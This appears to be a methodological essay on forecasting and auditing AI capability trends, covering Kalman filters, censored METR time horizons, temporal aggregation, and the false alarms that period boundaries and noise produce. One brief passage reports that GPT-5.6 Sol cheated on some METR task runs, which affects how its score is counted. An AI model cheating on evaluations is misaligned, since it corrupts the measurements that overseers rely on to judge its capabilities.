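The actual score of 167 is 1.65 points above the forecast. The filter raises the level by 0.54 × 1.65, to 166.2. It also raises the slope, because a level above the forecast suggests that growth was faster than assumed. The covariance between level and slope on the new date is C + ΔP_S + σ_S²Δ²/2 = 2.05, and dividing it by 4.90 gives a gain of 0.42 for the slope. The slope therefore rises by 0.42 × 1.65, from 14.2 to 14.9 points a year.

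If the same model had arrived after a year without any scores, the gain for the level would have been 0.85. The forecast is less reliable after a long gap, so the filter gives the new score more weight. An analyst doesn't have to set that weight by hand or fill in the days between releases.

The drift constants do have to come from somewhere. The standard method chooses the values that make the observed scores most probable, given each forecast:

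log-likelihood = −½ Σ [ln(2πV_i) + v_i²/V_i]

In this formula, v_i is the difference between score i and its forecast, and V_i is the variance of that difference. Thirteen records are too few to estimate σ_S precisely, so an analyst should repeat the forecast with several values of σ_S and show how much the forecast changes. The filter also assumes that errors average zero, but record scores tend to be too high.

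### Scores known only as bounds

METR reports the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" because METR's tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. If an analyst drops the result, the series loses one of its strongest models and the trend becomes too flat. Entering it as exactly 16 hours also biases the trend downwards.

The better method is to enter the result into the likelihood as a probability. For an ordinary score, the likelihood contains the probability density of that exact value. For a bound, it contains the probability of any value above the limit:

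P(horizon > 16 hours) = 1 − Φ((log₂ 16 − m) / √V)

Here m is the forecast of the logarithm of the horizon, and V is its variance, including measurement error. With base-2 logarithms, one unit of m is one doubling of the horizon.

For example, suppose two months of progress separate the model from Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, and √V is 0.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the forecast is 17 hours and the probability of exceeding 16 hours is 54%. If it doubles once a year, the forecast is 13.5 hours and the probability is 38%. A horizon above 16 hours is therefore 1.4 times as likely at the faster pace. If the bound were treated as a measurement of exactly 16 hours, the ratio would be only 1.04 (own calculations).

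Taking the bound into account raises the model's median estimate under the faster pace from 17 to about 24 hours. The new estimate depends mostly on the forecast, because the bound doesn't show how far above 16 hours the true horizon is. The ordinary Kalman update needs a specific value rather than a bound, so a common approximation replaces the bound with the mean and variance of the part of the forecast distribution above it.

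An analyst can treat missing training compute in the same way. If the compute of the largest training run must lie between two limits, such as the compute of a known earlier run and the capacity of a company's data centres, the likelihood includes the probability that it falls between them.

The human attempts that METR timed for its measure also provide some lower bounds. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task would take that person longer than six hours. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but it acknowledges that using them as bounds would lengthen the measured times.

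GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated, for example as failures or as successes. Averaging the results of two scoring rules gives a number that is correct under neither, and widening the error bar makes a choice of definition look like random noise. The analyst should run the forecast once under each rule, applying the same rule to older models. If only the newest model loses credit for cheating, the change of rule will look like slower progress.

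### Combining quarterly and annual forecasts

Compute data are often reported at several intervals, and separate forecasts for each interval rarely agree. For example, a quarterly model might predict chip shipments of 10, 12, 15 and 18 units for the next four quarters, a total of 55, while an annual model predicts 65. A temporal hierarchy links the intervals, and reconciliation adjusts the forecasts so that the quarterly figures add up to the annual one.

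The bottom-up method keeps the quarterly forecasts and uses their total of 55. A second method makes the smallest possible adjustments, measured by the sum of their squares. It adds 2 to each quarter, for a total of 63. A third method trusts each forecast according to its past errors. If the annual forecast has 16 times the error variance of each quarterly one and the errors are independent, this method adds 0.5 to each quarter, for a total of 57. In matrix form, all adjustments of this kind are

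reconciled forecasts = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ × original forecasts

where the matrix S contains the rules for adding up, and W contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors.

Neubauer and Filzmoser proved that the bottom-up method is optimal when the fine-grained series is an AR(1) process and the analyst knows the model. The annual forecast then receives no weight, because the quarterly data already contain everything it uses. The method cut the mean squared error of the coarse forecasts by 17% on new data in simulations with strongly persistent series and 100 coarse periods, 75 of them used for training. It did much worse when the quarterly model had too few autoregressive terms.

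Bottom-up forecasting had mixed results on real data. Bottom-up forecasts of monthly visits to emergency departments had 9% less squared error than direct monthly forecasts. Bottom-up forecasts of annual wool production in Australia had more than twice the squared error of direct forecasts. On 756 business and economic series from the M3 forecasting competition, bottom-up forecasts reduced the error by 9%, and a method based on past errors reduced it by 19%.

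All these series have regular intervals. Chip shipments fit the method because quarterly totals add up to annual totals, although the chip data cover only about four full years, compared with eight to 18 for the M3 series. Capability records fit much less well because they don't add up in this way. The best score at the end of the year is the same as the best score at the end of the fourth quarter.

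### The Granularity Paradox

A shorter interval gives a model more data but also requires more steps to reach the same date. A forecast for the next year takes one annual step, 12 monthly steps or 365 daily steps. A recursive model uses each forecast as the input for the next, so its errors can accumulate. In *The Granularity Paradox*, Moreira (2026) tested ten forecasting methods at six intervals, from daily to annual. The data were Portuguese government contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024, and the main measure was the percentage error in the predicted annual total.

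Linear regression on time had an error of 16–17% at every interval. It calculates each future value directly from the date, so the number of forecast steps doesn't matter. The error of ARIMAX, a recursive model that also uses total government contracting, rose from 14% with annual data to 33% with daily data. The error of Holt-Winters, which continually updates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, rose from 19% with monthly data to 426% with daily data.

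Daily data improved the forecasts of one neural network, an LSTM. Its error was 20% with monthly data, 36% with two-weekly data and 4% with daily data. Moreira attributes the improvement with daily data to the much larger number of observations. But this result comes from a single training run on one series, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The explanation for the failures is also incomplete. For a stable autoregressive process, the effect of an error in the coefficient φ fades in the long run, because the forecast returns to the mean. The effect grows without limit only if the estimated coefficient exceeds 1.

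Moreira found that a forecast that repeats the last value explained 78% of the variation in the daily training data but predicted new data worse than a constant average would. The problem is more extreme in a daily series of the best AI score, which was the same as the day before on more than 98% of days between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. A model that always predicts no change would fit this series almost perfectly but never forecast any progress.

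The resemblance is otherwise limited, because the procurement series has real observations at regular intervals, while most days in an AI series only repeat an earlier score. An LSTM could not learn from a daily capability series what it learned from daily contracts. Linear regression's steady performance is more relevant, since an analyst can fit a regression to the release dates without choosing an interval.

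### Quarterly compute and irregular scores

To use compute as a predictor of capability, an analyst has to combine quarterly figures with scores that arrive on arbitrary days. Averaging the scores by quarter discards their dates, and interpolating the compute data invents daily values. Mixed-frequency regression, often called MIDAS (mixed data sampling), avoids both by letting each score depend on several past quarters:

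score_i = a + b·t_i + c·(w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) + e_i

w_j = θ^j / (1 + θ + θ² + θ³)

Here x₀ is the newest quarterly figure available when model i was released, and x₁ to x₃ are the figures for the three quarters before it. One parameter, θ, determines all four weights. If θ is 0.5, the weights are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, from newest to oldest. If θ is above 1, the oldest quarter gets the most weight, which would make sense if developers need many months to turn new chips into a better model.

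Compute and capability have both risen for years, so the raw figures would be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other. The x values should therefore be deviations from the trend in compute. The equation then has three coefficients and θ to fit to small deviations in about 13 record scores, which is too little data. A continuous-time model can also combine the two series by treating each quarterly figure as the total of an unobserved daily flow. It makes better use of the dates but has just as few observations.

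### Epoch AI's forecast and its outcome

The trend that Epoch AI fitted to its data of 1 September 2026 gave a central forecast of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which was inside the interval and 1.7 points above the central forecast.

Epoch AI built the interval from its 500 bootstrap versions of the index. For each version, it measured how far the records scattered around the fitted line, which gave a bell-shaped forecast distribution. It then averaged the 500 distributions and took the 5th and 95th percentiles. The interval extends further above the central value than below it, probably because the records in each version are selected from noisy scores, which tends to raise the frontier slightly.

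The forecast was hard to get wrong because its interval applies to the next model that sets a record. Any new record had to beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points, which was already above the lower end of the interval, so the forecast could fail only if the score exceeded 170.8. That would have required a gain of 8.3 points in the 86 days since the last record, or 35 points a year. Any slower growth, even close to zero, would have counted as a success.

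A single success is weak evidence of good calibration, even for an ordinary 90% interval. If a well-calibrated method's intervals contain 90% of outcomes and an overconfident method's contain only 60%, one success favours good calibration by a factor of just 1.5. The success also doesn't help to choose between the bend and the jump that fitted the earlier records almost equally well. Extended to 3 September, those two lines predict 166.6 and 164.3 (arithmetic), both inside the interval.

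Several outcomes would provide a better test, especially if some of the forecasts were made a year or more in advance. Epoch AI's interval widens from 8.0 points on 9 June 2026 to 10.1 points on 1 January 2027 because the slope of the past trend is uncertain. The method assumes that the slope will stay the same, so the interval is likely to be too narrow for distant dates.

### What the question asks

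A forecast depends on the exact question as well as on the trend. "The best score by 31 December" means the highest score among models released by then, which can differ from the trend's value on that day. If the question also closes that day, only results the evaluator has already published count.

Epoch AI's trend reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, but this is the expected score of a record model released on that day. If records arrive every 48 days, the latest one will be 24 days old on average. If results take another 45 days to appear, the best published score will come from a model about 69 days old. At 14 points a year, this lowers the expected best published score by 2.6 points to 167.3 (own calculation), about the score GPT-6 Astra already had in September.

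A forecast also depends on whether it reports the mean or the median. Suppose the record is 167, and there is a 40% chance that a model scoring 171 will appear by the forecast date. The mean forecast is 168.6, but the median is 167. If a survey published only median answers, its results would seem to show that respondents expected no progress, even though they saw a 40% chance of a four-point gain. Asking when a score will pass a threshold avoids this problem, but the answer still depends on when companies release models.

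The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked a question in 2026 about METR's 80% time horizon, which is easier to measure than the 50% horizon. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, well within the range that METR's tasks can measure, but its 50% horizon is already at the limit. Because of this limit, Cotra's forecast may be impossible to score on METR's older tasks, which can't reliably distinguish her median of 24 hours from her 80th percentile of 40.

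The 80% horizon has a weakness of its own. METR explains that it calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, which has only two parameters. In terms of that curve,

80% horizon = 50% horizon × e^(−1.386/β)

where β is the steepness. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 2.0 hours. If a new model does better on the longest tasks and equally well on the rest, the fitted curve may become flatter. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.70, the 80% horizon falls to 1.7 hours, even though the new model is no worse at any task.

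A good forecasting question would therefore specify the success rate, the set of tasks and the rule for handling cheating. It would also set one deadline for a company to release the model and a later one for METR to publish the result.

### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks, he estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

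Some of this gap probably comes from the people used for comparison. METR's times are for skilled professionals new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that experts in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster. Even a real gap would not slow growth if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, work in companies would trail the benchmark trend by about 20 months. Naam recognises this, so his stronger claim is that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

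The underlying figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). As iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Two success rates are just enough to calculate both parameters of METR's curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths gives these horizons (own calculations):

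| Success rate | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Whether growth on real work is much slower than the benchmark trend therefore depends heavily on the success rate. At a 50% success rate, the doubling time is close to METR's recent figure of about four months, but at 80%, growth is several times slower, as Naam says. The 80% figures are less reliable because they describe tasks of about 15 minutes, while the data used here start at two hours. Naam's estimate, which uses more detailed data, gives a similar task length for October.

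Results on OpenAI's own benchmarks improved faster than in either row of the table. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, the horizon should have grown 3.8-fold in seven months, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling.

The success rates may understate progress, however. OpenAI warns that they also depend on which tasks its staff give to the agents, and staff may delegate harder work as the models improve. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. If the mix of attempts shifted from half monitoring and half coding to one-quarter monitoring and three-quarters coding, the overall success rate would fall from 52% to 38.5%, even though the agents were as capable as before. This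 is a composition effect, like the one that can make the growth of total computing power accelerate when no individual owner's growth does.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend and the capabilities index to predict very powerful AI soon. The comparison weakens such predictions because they assume that benchmark growth carries over to ordinary work. But data from OpenAI and Google can't show what is happening at Anthropic, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

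The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that public models understate the current pace and that AI could soon improve itself with little human help. The post appeared before Naam's, so it doesn't answer his argument. Its main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured acceleration in benchmark scores and so can't rule out slower growth in ordinary work.

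Analysts also disagree about what caused the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes most of it to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters for a forecast because spending growth can't accelerate indefinitely, whereas better AI could keep speeding up its own development.

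METR's November update partly fits both sides. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. To measure growth in real work directly, a company could keep a fixed sample of its past research tasks and have each new model attempt all of them, so that changes in what staff delegate don't affect the trend.

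## Detecting and correcting aggregation bias

Anyone with the published data can check for aggregation bias by repeating a calculation with other reasonable choices and by testing the method on artificial data with a known growth rate. These checks don't measure the bias directly, because nobody can observe the underlying process of AI progress.

Detecting aggregation bias may soon matter for policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds based on the rate of progress itself, because faster progress, whatever its cause, would increase the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and job losses. Under such a rule, aggregation bias could trigger costly safety measures by making progress appear to speed up when it hasn't, or delay necessary measures by hiding a real acceleration.

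### An audit in five steps

1. Reproduce the published figure from the published data. If this fails, the publisher has probably left out a date, a selection rule or a fitting step, and the remaining steps would test a different calculation.
2. Recalculate the figure from quarterly, half-yearly and yearly values, and start the periods in every possible month.
3. Remove each record model in turn, rebuild the frontier from the full list of models and fit the trend again.
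4. Repeat the calculation on an earlier edition of the data, first using only the models that appear in both editions.
5. Generate artificial data with constant growth, apply the publisher's method to them and count how often a change of pace appears.

The results of steps 2 to 4 will always differ somewhat. This is a concern when the spread is as large as the difference the claim depends on, or when the direction of a change reverses. In step 5, a published change of pace is weak evidence if a change at least as large appears in more than about 5% of the artificial datasets generated with constant growth.

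### Testing a trend of 14 points a year

A good test case is Epoch AI's claim that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 13 record models in its September 2026 table give 14.2 points a year, so the 14-point figure passes the first step. For the second step, the table below shows the lowest and highest rates across all starting months (own calculations).

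| Data used | Starting months | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend through quarter-end values | 3 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Trend through half-year-end values | 6 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Change over one year | 12 | 12.4 | 16.4 |

The widest spread, 4.0 points, is only half of the eight-point gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. A rise from 14 to 16 points a year would be too small to support a claim that growth had sped up, because moving the boundaries of the periods can produce that difference.

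Rebuilding the frontier matters in the third step. Deleting o1 from the list of 13 records raises the slope to 14.6, but rebuilding the frontier without o1 raises it to 15.2, because DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would each have set a record. Across all 13 removals, the slope ranges from 13.6, when the standard GPT-5.5 replaces GPT-5.5 Pro, to the 15.2 found without o1.

A similar test can show whether one curve reliably fits better than another. When Epoch AI compared eight curves, it removed single observations or blocks of days, and counted a curve as roughly tied with the best-fitting one if it fit best in at least 5% of these trials.

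The fourth step also changes the trend little. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in the edition behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.06 in the September table. Restoring the old score raises the slope by less than 0.1 points a year. Revising several scores together has a larger effect. For example, the rise from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro differs by 0.9 points a year between the editions. An audit should start with a saved copy of the data, because the current table soon changes. By 17 November 2026, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

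If the published figure is a forecast, the second step needs an error measure that does not depend on the interval. In Moreira's procurement data, a forecast that repeats the last value had a typical error of €25.8 million per quarter and €14.5 million per month. The monthly forecast looks better only because a month's spending is smaller. Over the whole forecast period, its error in total spending was 26%, compared with 17% for the quarterly forecast.

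### Simulating constant growth

Simulation can reveal a false change of pace that every version of the real data shares. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the record models and use its slope as the constant growth rate.
2. Create one artificial model for each real release date, including releases that set no record. Its true capability is the height of the line on that date minus a shortfall, drawn at random from the shortfalls of real models.
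3. Add a measurement error based on the published intervals, with one part common to all models and one part specific to each.
4. Rebuild the frontier and repeat everything the publisher did, including any search for the best breakpoint or starting date.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times and count the runs with a change of pace at least as large as the published one.

With 2,000 runs, a share of 5% has a standard error of half a percentage point, which is precise enough. The observed shortfalls already contain measurement error, so the analyst should reduce their spread before adding more error, or the simulation will include the same error twice.

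Release dates can make progress seem to change pace even without noise. Suppose the frontier had advanced by exactly 14 points a year since GPT-4, and the same 18 models had set the records on the same days. The table compares the gains this would produce with the real ones (own calculations).

| Method | Gains with constant growth | Real gains |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end values, 2024 and 2025 | 24.7; 13.8 | 16.5; 12.4 |
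| Annual averages, 2024 and 2025 | 15.2; 15.9 | 4.7; 16.7 |
| June to June, to 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 17.8; 13.6; 14.0 | 3.8; 17.5; 15.0 |

Even if growth had been constant, year-end values would show a 44% slowdown from 2024 to 2025 because the two gains cover different lengths of time. GPT-4 still held the record at the end of 2023, so the gain for 2024 covers the 644 days between GPT-4 and o1. The gain for 2025 covers only the 359 days between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The observed slowdown in year-end values was 25%, so the release dates alone could account for it.

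Release dates can explain the apparent slowdown in 2025 but not the earlier speed-up in the annual averages. If growth had been constant, the same release dates would have produced nearly equal gains in the two years, but the actual gain more than tripled from the first year to the second. The June figures support this conclusion, because constant growth would have produced a large gain in the first year, when the actual gain was small.

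This calculation assumes that no other model would have set a record. If growth had been constant, some model would probably have beaten GPT-4 during 2023. A new record on the last day of that year would have made the year-end gains 13.5 and 13.8, with no false slowdown. A simulation that includes all releases shows how often each outcome occurs.

### How much noise to add

The 13 records since September 2024 typically lie 1.2 points from their trend line. If one record falls exactly on each period boundary and has an independent error of that size, constant growth of 14 points a year produces the following false alarms (own calculations):

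| Periods compared | Chance that growth appears to double or halve |
|---|---|
| Two consecutive quarters | 44% |
| Two consecutive half-years | 12% |
| Two consecutive years | 0.2% |

Uneven release dates raise the chance of a false alarm, and so does comparing many periods. Five half-years allow four comparisons, and the chance of at least one false alarm among them can be as high as 48%.

The errors may also grow over time as scores approach a benchmark's ceiling. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, estimates how precisely one benchmark result determines a model's capability. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The S-shaped curve relating capability to score is almost flat near the ceiling, so a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in capability.

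The size of this effect depends on how noise varies with the score. The post's figures match an assumption of equal noise at every score, which makes capability 5.3 times as uncertain at a score of 95% as at 50%. In the model Epoch AI uses for the index, noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so the factor is only 2.3. Under either assumption, if the newest models score close to the maximum on most tests, a simulation that gives all models equal errors will produce too few false changes at the end of the record.

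### A false alarm rate of 38%

Ho and colleagues used this kind of simulation to test their method for detecting sudden accelerations. They generated models and benchmarks, tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated capabilities from the scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier and reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a chosen factor.

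When growth really doubled, the method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the datasets with constant growth. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, not as proof.

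The test by Ho and colleagues uses only the ratio between the slopes after and before a bend, with a threshold of 2. When the bend is near the end of the record, few models come after it, and a line through a few noisy scores can easily be twice as steep as the long trend before it. An analyst can correct for this by raising the threshold until only 5% of the constant-growth datasets exceed it, although the test will then take longer to detect a real change. On real data, the method found a bend in spring 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below the original threshold.

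The simulated release dates were spread evenly over the whole period, so they don't include long gaps like the year GPT-4 spent at the top. The simulated accelerations were also sudden, and Epoch AI points out that real ones may be more continuous and need methods designed for them. An auditor should run a second simulation with a gradual acceleration. If the method rarely detects it, a published finding of "no change" is weak evidence against a gradual acceleration.

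### Fitting dated values and totals

Once the audit has found a problem, the simplest correction for scores is to fit the trend to the original dated observations instead of period values. This removes the effect of period boundaries but still assumes that the dates are right and that a straight line describes the trend well.

For shipments and spending, the original observations are often themselves totals. A yearly total is not the value on any particular day, so the analyst should fit a growth curve whose area over each period matches the reported total. If the rate at time t is A·e^(bt), then

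total from t₁ to t₂ = A × (e^(b·t₂) − e^(b·t₁)) / b

Suppose a company buys 100 units of computing power in one year and 300 in the next. Under constant exponential growth, the second total is e^b times the first, so the growth rate b is ln 3, or 1.10 a year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or 7.6 months. The purchasing rate at the start of the first year, A, is 54.9 units a year. By the end of the second year, the rate is nine times that, or 494 units a year. This is 65% above the second year's total, so an analyst who uses that total as the current rate underestimates it.

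The result depends on the assumed curve. If purchases had risen in a straight line from zero, the yearly totals would still have been 100 and 300, but the annual rate at the end of the second year would have been 400. A third year's total would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 900 under exponential growth and 500 under straight-line growth.

The formula works for periods of any length, so it can combine yearly and quarterly figures. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Treating these figures as three years apart gives a growth factor of 4.5 a year. Treating each figure as the rate on the last day of its period gives 5.2. Fitting a curve with a constant growth rate to the two totals gives 4.4 (own calculations), which is closer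 to Epoch AI's headline figure of fourfold growth.

### Estimating quarters from yearly totals

When an analyst needs quarterly values but has only yearly totals, dividing each total by four creates a false jump at the start of each year. Temporal disaggregation methods avoid this by estimating a smoother quarterly series that still adds up to the reported totals, usually using a related quarterly series called an indicator. For a cloud company's chip purchases, the indicator could be the chip supplier's quarterly revenue.

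The economist Frank Denton published one such method in 1971. It keeps the difference between the estimate x and the indicator z as steady as possible by minimising

Σ [(x_t − z_t) − (x_{t−1} − z_{t−1})]²

while requiring the four quarters of each year to add up to its total. A common variant does the same with the ratio of x to z, which suits series that grow by a percentage.

The choice of indicator strongly affects the most recent quarters. The table shows the totals of 100 and 300 divided in three ways. The Denton column uses a constant indicator, so the method finds the smoothest path (own calculations).

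| Quarter | Equal shares | Denton, constant indicator | Constant exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 25 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| Year 1, Q2 | 25 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Year 1, Q3 | 25 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 25 | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 75 | 59.1 | 47.4 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 75 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 75 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 75 | 86.4 | 108.1 |

In the Denton column, growth seems to slow from 50% a quarter to less than 6%. If growth was constant at 32% a quarter, the whole slowdown comes from the method. The smoothest path levels off at the end because there is no later total for it to rise towards. Such a series is therefore unsuitable for judging whether growth has slowed recently.

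Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin, also in 1971, proposed estimating how strongly the two series are related instead of fixing it in advance. They assume that

quarterly value = β × indicator + deviation

The same equation must then hold for yearly totals, so the analyst can estimate β from them. Multiplying the quarterly indicator by β gives a first estimate for each quarter. If these estimates don't add up to the year's total, the method spreads the remainder over the quarters. In the usual version, deviations persist from one quarter to the next, so the correction changes gradually, without a jump at New Year. The method assumes that the relation between yearly totals also holds from quarter to quarter.

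Dong and colleagues list several later approaches, including one by Harvey and Chung (2000) that uses the Kalman filter and belongs to the same family as the continuous-time model for irregular scores. None of these methods suits the capability frontier, because benchmark scores don't add up to a yearly total.

An analyst cannot use the estimated quarters to test how the series is related to its indicator. Suppose the supplier's revenue was 10, 12, 13 and 15 in the first year and 25, 30, 45 and 50 in the second. The yearly totals are 50 and 150, exactly half of the company's purchases, so β is 2. The method then estimates quarterly purchases of 20, 24, 26 and 30, followed by 50, 60, 90 and 100. These estimates correlate perfectly with the supplier's revenue, and would do so even if the company had actually spread each year's purchases evenly across the quarters.

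A test of timing would fail for the same reason. Even if the company's purchases followed the supplier's revenue by six months, the estimated series would still move in the same quarter as the revenue. Only the two yearly totals provide independent evidence about the relation.

### Uncertain dates

When the exact date of an observation is unknown, the analyst can enter it as an interval, such as August to September 2026 for when Anthropic's unreleased Model 3 finished training. The analyst then draws a date at random from the interval, rebuilds the frontier, fits the trend, and repeats this many times. The extra spread in the slopes is the uncertainty due to the dates. The method assumes that the true date lies inside the interval and, in its simplest form, that each day is equally likely and the date errors for different models are independent.

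Such date errors hardly matter for a long trend. If each of the 13 record dates since September 2024 could be wrong by up to 15 days in either direction, independent errors would give the slope a standard deviation of about 0.2 points a year. Including this would only slightly raise the ordinary standard error of 0.6. In the worst case, with the early dates too early and the late dates too late, or the reverse, the slope would be wrong by about one point a year (own calculations).

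Analysts should use an interval only for a date that nobody knows. The disagreement over Gemini 2.5 Pro's date is partly about whether to count the announcement or a later version of the product. Drawing dates at random from the two weeks between them would make a choice of definition look like measurement error. Analysts should use one definition for all models, or show the result under each definition.

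### Shrinking noisy scores before taking the maximum

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. One remedy is to move each score towards the value that the analyst would have expected without it, and to move unreliable scores further:

adjusted score = expected value + B × (score − expected value)

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and τ is the standard deviation of true capability around the expected value. If there is no measurement error, B is 1 and the score stays as it is.

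Suppose the analyst expects two new models to score 161, with a τ of 2 points. The first scores 164 with a measurement error of 1.5 points, so B is 0.64 and its adjusted score is 162.9. The second scores 163.2, but its error is only 0.5 points because evaluators have tested it on many more benchmarks. Its B is 0.94 and its adjusted score is 163.1, so it holds the record despite its lower raw score.

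The expected value is hard to choose. If the analyst takes it from a straight trend line, the adjustment pulls every unusually high score towards that line. With a B of 0.64, a real jump of 3 points appears as 1.9 points. Testing the adjusted scores for a change of pace would then be circular, as it is with quarterly values estimated from an indicator. For that test, the average of comparable models released at about the same time is a safer expected value.

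Epoch AI's published index doesn't pull a model's estimated capability towards its group or the trend, because the calculation starts by treating all capabilities within a wide range as equally likely. An analyst who draws random scores from the published intervals and takes the highest in each draw makes the upward bias in the top score worse, because every draw adds new noise to estimates that already contain some. For several equally capable models, the bias grows by a factor of √2, or 41%.

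A hierarchical model estimates τ, the expected value and the individual scores together from the data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed one for AI evaluations, HiBayES, intended particularly for cases with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Such models assume that the systems in a group are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another.

### What no correction can recover

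No correction can recover the path between two observations, so any finer pattern comes from an indicator or an assumption. Mlikota found that even unlimited end-of-period values can fail to show which of two candidate processes produced them.

The audit also doesn't remove errors common to all the data at any step. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted their index each time. The frontier's median slope was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But if most benchmarks exaggerate recent progress because they contain tasks with checkable answers, a random selection will exaggerate it too.

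Simulation can show how much a trend would change if the data were missing a strong model that a company had kept private, but it can't show whether such a model exists.

### What a published trend should state

A reader can carry out the audit only if the publisher describes each choice. The table lists the six things a publisher should state about a trend, with Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 as an example.

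| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Which event dates each observation, and how precisely | Public release, to the day |
| Selection | Which models or machines the series includes | Models that set a record on the index |
| Interval | The length of each period and how it is summarised | None; each model keeps its own date |
| Window | The first and last dates, and the reason for the start | 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026; starts with the first reasoning models |
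| Data edition | The date of the dataset and the version of the method | Data of 1 September 2026; index method used before the Bayesian update of November 2026 |
| Independent observations | How many separate measurements the trend contains | At most 13, ten of them from OpenAI |

The last item needs the most care. Copied or interpolated values don't count as independent observations, and neighbouring errors in the same direction reduce the number further. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is φ and fades steadily with distance, n observations are equivalent to about n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ) independent ones. For the 13 records, φ is 0.03, so they are equivalent to about 12 (own calculation). This figure doesn't account for errors that all OpenAI models might share.
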